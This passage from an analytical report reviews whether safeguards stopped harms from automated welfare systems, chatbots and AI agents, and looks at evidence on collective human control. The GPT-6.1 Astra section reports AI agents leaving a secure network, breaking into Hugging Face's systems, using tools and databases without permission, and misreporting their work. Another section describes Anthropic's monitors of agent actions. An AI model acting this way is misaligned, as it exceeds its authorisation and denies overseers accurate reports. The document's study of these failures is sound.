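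Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the government in March 2018, and a trade union federation later joined them. In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

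SyRI may not have been AI. The government said it was a simple decision tree, which compared existing records using a fixed series of questions. The judges could not check this because the government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew its criteria. The judges assumed SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but pointed out that the law allowed it.

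The ruling probably kept the government from using SyRI in more neighbourhoods. It came too late to prevent all harm, because public bodies had launched five SyRI projects since 2015, in places such as Rotterdam and Haarlem, and the residents had already lost some of their privacy. Nobody outside the government can say how many people SyRI would have wrongly accused had it continued, because the secrecy that helped make it unlawful also hid its mistakes.

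OpenGlobalRights considers both this victory and the government's resignation over childcare benefits hollow. The same parties and prime minister returned to power, and a bill then before parliament, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", would have let public bodies and private companies share even more data. It does credit the pressure with one lasting gain, a government promise to make public bodies register their algorithms and assess their effects on human rights.

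### Robodebt, a scheme without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that simple automation can do as much damage as AI. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and count that amount as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She could then receive a bill unless she found old payslips to prove otherwise.

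Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves. Robodebt removed most of that work and left it to the recipient to disprove the debt.

The law already prohibited this, and people inside the government had reason to know it. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that such averaging did not fit social security law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that the resulting debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal. The rulings applied only to the people who had brought the cases, so it could keep raising debts this way against everyone else. It stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later refunded more than A$700 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

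Individual appeals therefore helped some of the people who made them but did little for anyone else. If one successful appeal had obliged the government to review every similar debt, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier. A new law covering only AI might not have helped at all, because the software did little more than divide annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

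Amsterdam tried to learn from these scandals. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would choose which applications to refer. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

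Smart Check had most of the safeguards that advocates of ethical AI recommend. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists several impact assessments and training against automation bias. It also describes a review process in which three members of staff would each have to consider a flagged application before the city decided on it.

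The city consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The members persuaded the city to use less information about applicants, but they opposed the whole project. In March 2022 they asked the city to stop the project because they thought it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

It first ran the model on past applications, which had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures showing that even this result depended on how the city measured fairness:

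| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong than a Dutch one. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, the flag was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that each group would face a similar rate of needless investigations.

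To narrow the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, the city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. That gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

The city then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, and this time people it flagged could face an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the bias in the first version. In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus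 €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte.

The pilot probably prevented harm, because using the model permanently would have led to more needless investigations. But the evidence of bias was weaker than it looks, because if equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the sexes about one time in six.

Investigations probably rose because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model therefore flagged too many people, which the city could have corrected by raising the score needed for a flag. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to improve the model.

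Cancelling Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's process fair, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Stopping a biased system reduces discrimination only if its replacement is less biased. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

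The Participation Council had objected before the pilot affected anyone, but it had no power to stop the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, wondered why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Better bias tests would not have led the city to this idea, because they measure how fairly the software selects people for investigation, and de Zwart was questioning its purpose.

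### Companion chatbots

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It said the app had no real age check and gave replies unsuitable for children. It acted under data protection law, two years before the EU's bans on manipulation took effect. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the company's age checks were still inadequate.

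The authority acted without waiting for proof that Replika had harmed anyone. This makes the effect hard to judge, because nobody knows how many Italian children used the app, how many would have been harmed, or how many moved to another chatbot. Around the same time, Luka restricted erotic conversations, and some adult users grieved as if they had lost a partner, which suggests that measures to protect future users from dependence can hurt people who are already dependent.

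Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, restricted children's access only after lawsuits. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. The company introduced extra protections for teenagers, then announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s the following month. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases, so those will not establish whether its chatbots caused the harm.

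The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but they weren't the only pressure. California had just passed its law on companion chatbots, and US senators had proposed banning them for children. The restriction works only if the company can tell who is a child. A teenager who enters a false date of birth or switches to a less careful service may be no safer.

In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before new Chinese rules took effect. The timing suggests that the rules were the reason, so this is good evidence that a law can change a product before anyone enforces it. It is much weaker evidence that the law prevented harm, because removing the agents affected users who might have enjoyed them without any problem as well as those who might have become dependent on them.

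### AI agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a secure network and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The network was the main safeguard, and it failed to contain the agents. OpenAI was also slow to discover what had happened. By its own account, published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so its ability to stop them was of little use during the attack.

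OpenAI's agents also interacted inappropriately with American government websites, according to s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI said the agents had stolen no private data in the incidents it had examined. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that OpenAI has also apologised for how it responded when its agents accessed an Australian health database without permission.

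On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) links the problem to OpenAI's effort to make the model work more independently and persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, the model sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission. It was also more likely than its predecessor to give misleading accounts of its work. Misleading accounts are especially serious for human oversight, because a person who relies on them may see no reason to intervene.

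Without these tests, the model would probably have reached users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October. Some of those users would likely have run into the same problem, since other OpenAI agents had already gone beyond their limits. It is unclear how much harm this would have caused, because many users would have given the model little access to anything important, and other safeguards might have stopped it.

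OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers won't want an agent that misreports its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do with a profitable model whose faults customers couldn't see.

OpenAI's standard did not stop it from releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model that showed some worrying behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyber tests. The Citizen reports this finding as being about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the institute tested the earlier model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra kept to more safety restrictions overall than its predecessor.

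Withholding a model from the public doesn't protect people from what it does inside the company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an internal test. Withholding a model may also only postpone the harm. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay to the launch, and Origo reports that OpenAI may train later models from the same base. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence would add a check before a developer builds a more powerful system, earlier than the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

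### What the cases have in common

The table sorts the cases by what the safeguards achieved, though some fit more than one category. For example, courts and tribunals failed to stop Robodebt for years before a court case helped to end it.

| Outcome | Case | Technology | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably prevented beforehand | Amsterdam's Smart Check | Machine learning | The city cancelled it after a pilot, before permanent use, though the pilot affected real applicants |
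| Probably prevented beforehand | GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier model | OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the planned release |
| Stopped after harm | SyRI | Decision tree, according to the government | A court struck down the law after public bodies had used the system in several neighbourhoods |
| Stopped after harm | Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | The government gave in to a court challenge after years of unlawful debts |
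| Stopped after alleged harm | Character.AI | Chatbot | The company restricted children's access after families sued |
| Failed | Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning risk model, combined with a harsh law | Officials, courts and oversight bodies did not protect parents for years |
| Failed | Hugging Face incident | AI agents | The secure network did not contain the agents, and OpenAI identified them a week after the attack ended |
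| Cannot be told | Replika in Italy | Chatbot | The authority acted on a risk, and nobody measured the effect on users |
| Cannot be told | ByteDance and Alibaba | Chatbots | The agents' removal doesn't reveal how many users they would have harmed |

In the Amsterdam and GPT-6.1 Astra cases, the organisation tested for a specific problem before full use, and someone with the authority to stop the project acted on a bad result. The people affected had much less power. Dutch parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and Australians who won their appeals couldn't stop the government from sending the same kind of bill to others. Ending SyRI and Robodebt took organised legal action.

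Most of the laws that made a difference were not about AI. The Dutch judges relied on the right to private life, the Italian authority on data protection, and the Australian courts on ordinary social security law. China's rules on AI are the exception. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply in any of these cases, so the cases don't show that laws on AI are useless.

The table's two probable successes out of nine can't be read as a 22% success rate either, because these cases are known mainly because of scandals, court rulings or public announcements. Most of them concern harm to individuals or breaches of security, and none tests whether safeguards can preserve a society's ability to direct itself.

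Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting from a list of systems rather than from known scandals. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists systems in development, in use and out of use, so they could pick entries at random and find out what happened to each. They would need more information than the register now provides. For example, the entry for Smart Check lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do, and it omits the pilot's results.

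## Are people keeping collective control?

There is no accepted index of how much collective influence people have over their economy, culture or government. The evidence comes from separate fields, and most of it measures how much work people delegate to AI.

People can delegate work without losing influence over it. A town council can let software draft its budget and still control the budget if councillors can reject the draft, staff can write another, and residents can vote the councillors out. The council starts to lose control when any of these stops being true.

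### Fewer openings for young workers

If AI is weakening people's influence through the economy, employers should need people less. The most detailed recent American data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

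Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which inflates the growth figures, but they don't seem to show a general replacement of workers.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to 2022, their employment was therefore about 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

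Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. California's ban on firing people on the basis of AI alone therefore doesn't help most of those affected, because they were never hired. The EU's delayed rules on hiring software wouldn't help much either, since they govern how employers choose between applicants but still let them hire fewer people.

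Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Remote work could also explain it, since it may make beginners harder to train. They tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group, at firms with records since 2018.

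| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| Both, plus sensitivity to interest rates | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Remote work explains little of the gap, while education explains about half. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may mainly affect the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. The exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

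Steady graduate unemployment would not show that graduates are keeping the jobs they trained for, because a trained programmer who now works in a warehouse still counts as employed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because less exposed occupations took on more of them.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to help them do the tasks. This fits the view that AI can extend people's work instead of replacing it, but some jobs may be easier to hand over to AI entirely, however a company designs the product.

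Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so this gap has probably had little effect on the bargaining power of workers as a whole. It could matter more later. A firm that stops hiring junior accountants today may find in ten years that few people can check its accounting software. Even if it quickly resumed hiring, the new accountants would need years to gain the experience. Labour's share of national income and what workers win when they strike would measure bargaining power better than a count of jobs.

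### How much of AI research people still direct

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is the fourth level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the levels:

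- at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction;
- at level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises;
- at level 5, AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without anyone.

More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5.

People can supervise AI agents while paying very little attention to any one action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another automated system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

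Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so a person sees about one in every one to two million this way. Staff also look at the work of agents they direct, but a fault that spreads across many agents might be visible only to the monitors. The reported figures don't include how many bad actions the monitors miss, so a low rate of blocking could mean either well-behaved agents or a weak monitor. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by planting known bad actions and counting how many get through.

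Faster AI also puts pressure on the checks that people do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Suppose a project takes eight days of coding and two days of review. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes two days, and the company can go faster only by shortening the review.

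The 26% figure should be read with caution. Anthropic compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier reports on AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

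Anthropic's planned outside evaluators would monitor measures like these, and the company wants other laboratories to publish their own. So far, the series has only one company's figures for February and August, too few to show a trend for the industry.

Data on Anthropic's customers suggest that large-scale delegation is still unusual. Anthropic measured how long its programming tool, Claude Code, works before returning to the user. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one in a thousand of these stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A few users were handing over much longer jobs, but most shorter stretches hardly changed in length.

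Anthropic describes delegation, since by its account managers could still switch the agents off. That doesn't settle whether its researchers could carry on at a useful pace without them. The public had little say over this research even when people did all of it, so keeping Anthropic's staff in charge would preserve only the staff's control, which is much narrower than control by society.

### Can AI change what voters want?

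Voters can keep every formal right and still lose influence if whoever runs the most persuasive software can change their minds at will. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive current models are in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

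AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours each researching them. Many then practised against the same AI and still trailed by 4.1 points. The debaters drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

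AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something unrelated, while those who had talked to fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

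One conversation, then, rarely changes someone's politics for long. But a campaign could talk to the same voter every week, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also paid people to chat, typically for 14 minutes, and unpaid voters might leave sooner. The human persuaders were strangers, so a friend might still be more persuasive than a machine.

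In these experiments, people chose which positions the models argued for. If campaigns use such models widely, influence could pass to whoever can afford the best model, or to the companies that decide what their models will argue for, leaving most people with less say. Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities, but also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

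Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, disclosure did not weaken the effect of flattering advice. Limiting how fast and how much a political chatbot can write looks like a more promising rule, because it removed AI's advantage over trained debaters. But it would also limit how much accurate information the chatbot could give, and one set of experiments is weak grounds for a law.

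### AI in the European Parliament

Legislatures are supposed to turn what voters want into decisions. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on how EU institutions should use AI. The resolution says that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes that the resolution is not binding.

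Members of the European Parliament already use AI for much of the work that comes before a vote. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that staff increasingly come across amendments written by AI, some citing laws that don't exist. An AI tool gave one member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's legal experts needed two days to show that it was wrong.

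The Czech news service Update EU reports claims from unnamed sources that some members of the European Parliament use AI to inflate their activity records by tabling more amendments and sending the European Commission more written questions. Other sources say that the Commission uses AI to answer the questions. If both claims are right, software may be writing both the questions and the answers in an exchange meant to let elected members hold officials to account. Members are still holding officials to account if they read the answers and act on them, and questions asked only to raise a member's count did not serve that purpose before AI either.

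The table applies the three warning signs from the RAND interview to the Parliament, along with its capacity to go back to human work.

| Indicator | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Staff have caught some false references | How often members reject or change AI drafts, and how many mistakes get through |
| Time to decide | Disproving one wrong answer took two days | How long members and staff spend on each amendment, and how this has changed |
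| Scope of AI authority | AI helps with transcripts, translation, research, amendments and questions, while members vote | Which texts AI drafted, and whether software that sorts amendments affects which ones members discuss |
| Capacity to resume human work | The Parliament's lawyers could still find an error | Whether members' offices could do their usual work without AI, and how much slower they would be |

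The largest gap is that members of the Parliament, who vote on the laws, don't have to disclose their use of AI for speeches or amendments, while staff have had to disclose theirs since 2024. A binding rule for members might require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, wants anyone who reads a new regulation to be able to see who decided on it, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Readers can now see who proposed an amendment, but may not be able to tell whether that person wrote it.

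An override rate, the share of AI drafts that staff change, would be easy to misread. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a mistake and staff correct half of them, so they change 10% of drafts. If a better model makes mistakes in only 5% of drafts, equally careful staff will change 2.5%. Staff would seem to be deferring more to the AI, even though they were checking its drafts just as carefully. The Parliament would also need experts to check a random sample of finished texts and count the remaining mistakes.

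Checking time matters because AI can produce errors much faster than lawyers can disprove them. If members brought in 50 wrong answers a month and each took a team two days to disprove, the work would occupy five teams full time. The lawyers would then have to check less or take longer, and members could rely on them less in either case.

### Keeping a way back

An institution can more easily reverse a choice to delegate if it controls the tools or can replace them. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, argues that AI allows less of this than the early internet did. Anyone could publish or build on the internet's open protocols, and users could leave one service for another. He says the most powerful AI systems concentrate control with their owners and deepen dependence on them. He puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively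 zero".

He offers no data to support such a confident number, and he accepts that openness did not prevent a few companies from dominating much of the internet. He also makes an exception for open-source models and models that people can run on their own computers. The Parliament is testing something similar. Update EU reports that the Parliament's EPGenAI Hub will let members choose between weaker models on the Parliament's own infrastructure and stronger ones in outside data centres. If nearly everyone came to depend on the stronger models, few members would be prepared to switch to the weaker ones, even though they could.

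People's sense of control is an uncertain guide to whether they still have it. Boudreaux told RAND that losing agency could feel like a convenience or a relief, and he now writes down his own ideas before he asks a model. People can also feel powerless for reasons unrelated to AI, such as living in a constituency where one party always wins. Surveys are more useful for finding out what people want. They could ask which decisions people would never hand over to AI, and researchers could compare the answers with what institutions do. The Parliament's vote shows where most of its voting members stand, but some of them may be letting a chatbot write their amendments.

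### What would count as a trend

The figures so far fit both sides of the argument. Those who think people can adapt can point to rising employment, fading persuasion and a Parliament in which people still vote, while those who expect gradual disempowerment can cite the gap for young workers and the speed of the change at Anthropic. The two sides would expect different outcomes over the next five or ten years.

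| Area | If people are keeping control | If people are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The gap for young workers stops growing, and labour keeps its share of national income | The gap spreads to experienced workers, labour's share falls for years, and strikes achieve less |
| AI research | Outside evaluators find that people understand AI-led work and can redirect it | AI leads more of the work, people examine no more of it, and planted faults get through |
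| Persuasion | Effects fade even after repeated conversations, and rival campaigns cancel each other out | Effects build up, and the side with the better model usually wins |
| Parliament | Members disclose and revise AI drafts, and can work without them | More mistakes survive, and members can't explain their own amendments |

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a design or a law on collective control. The Parliament could test at least one rule, because its disclosure requirement covers staff but not members. If it extended the requirement to members, researchers could use staff as a comparison group to see whether members began to revise AI drafts more often. The resolution's proposed "AI observatory", which would study AI's effects on democratic processes, could make this comparison. As with the EU's high-risk rules, the observatory would have to start collecting data before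 the change.
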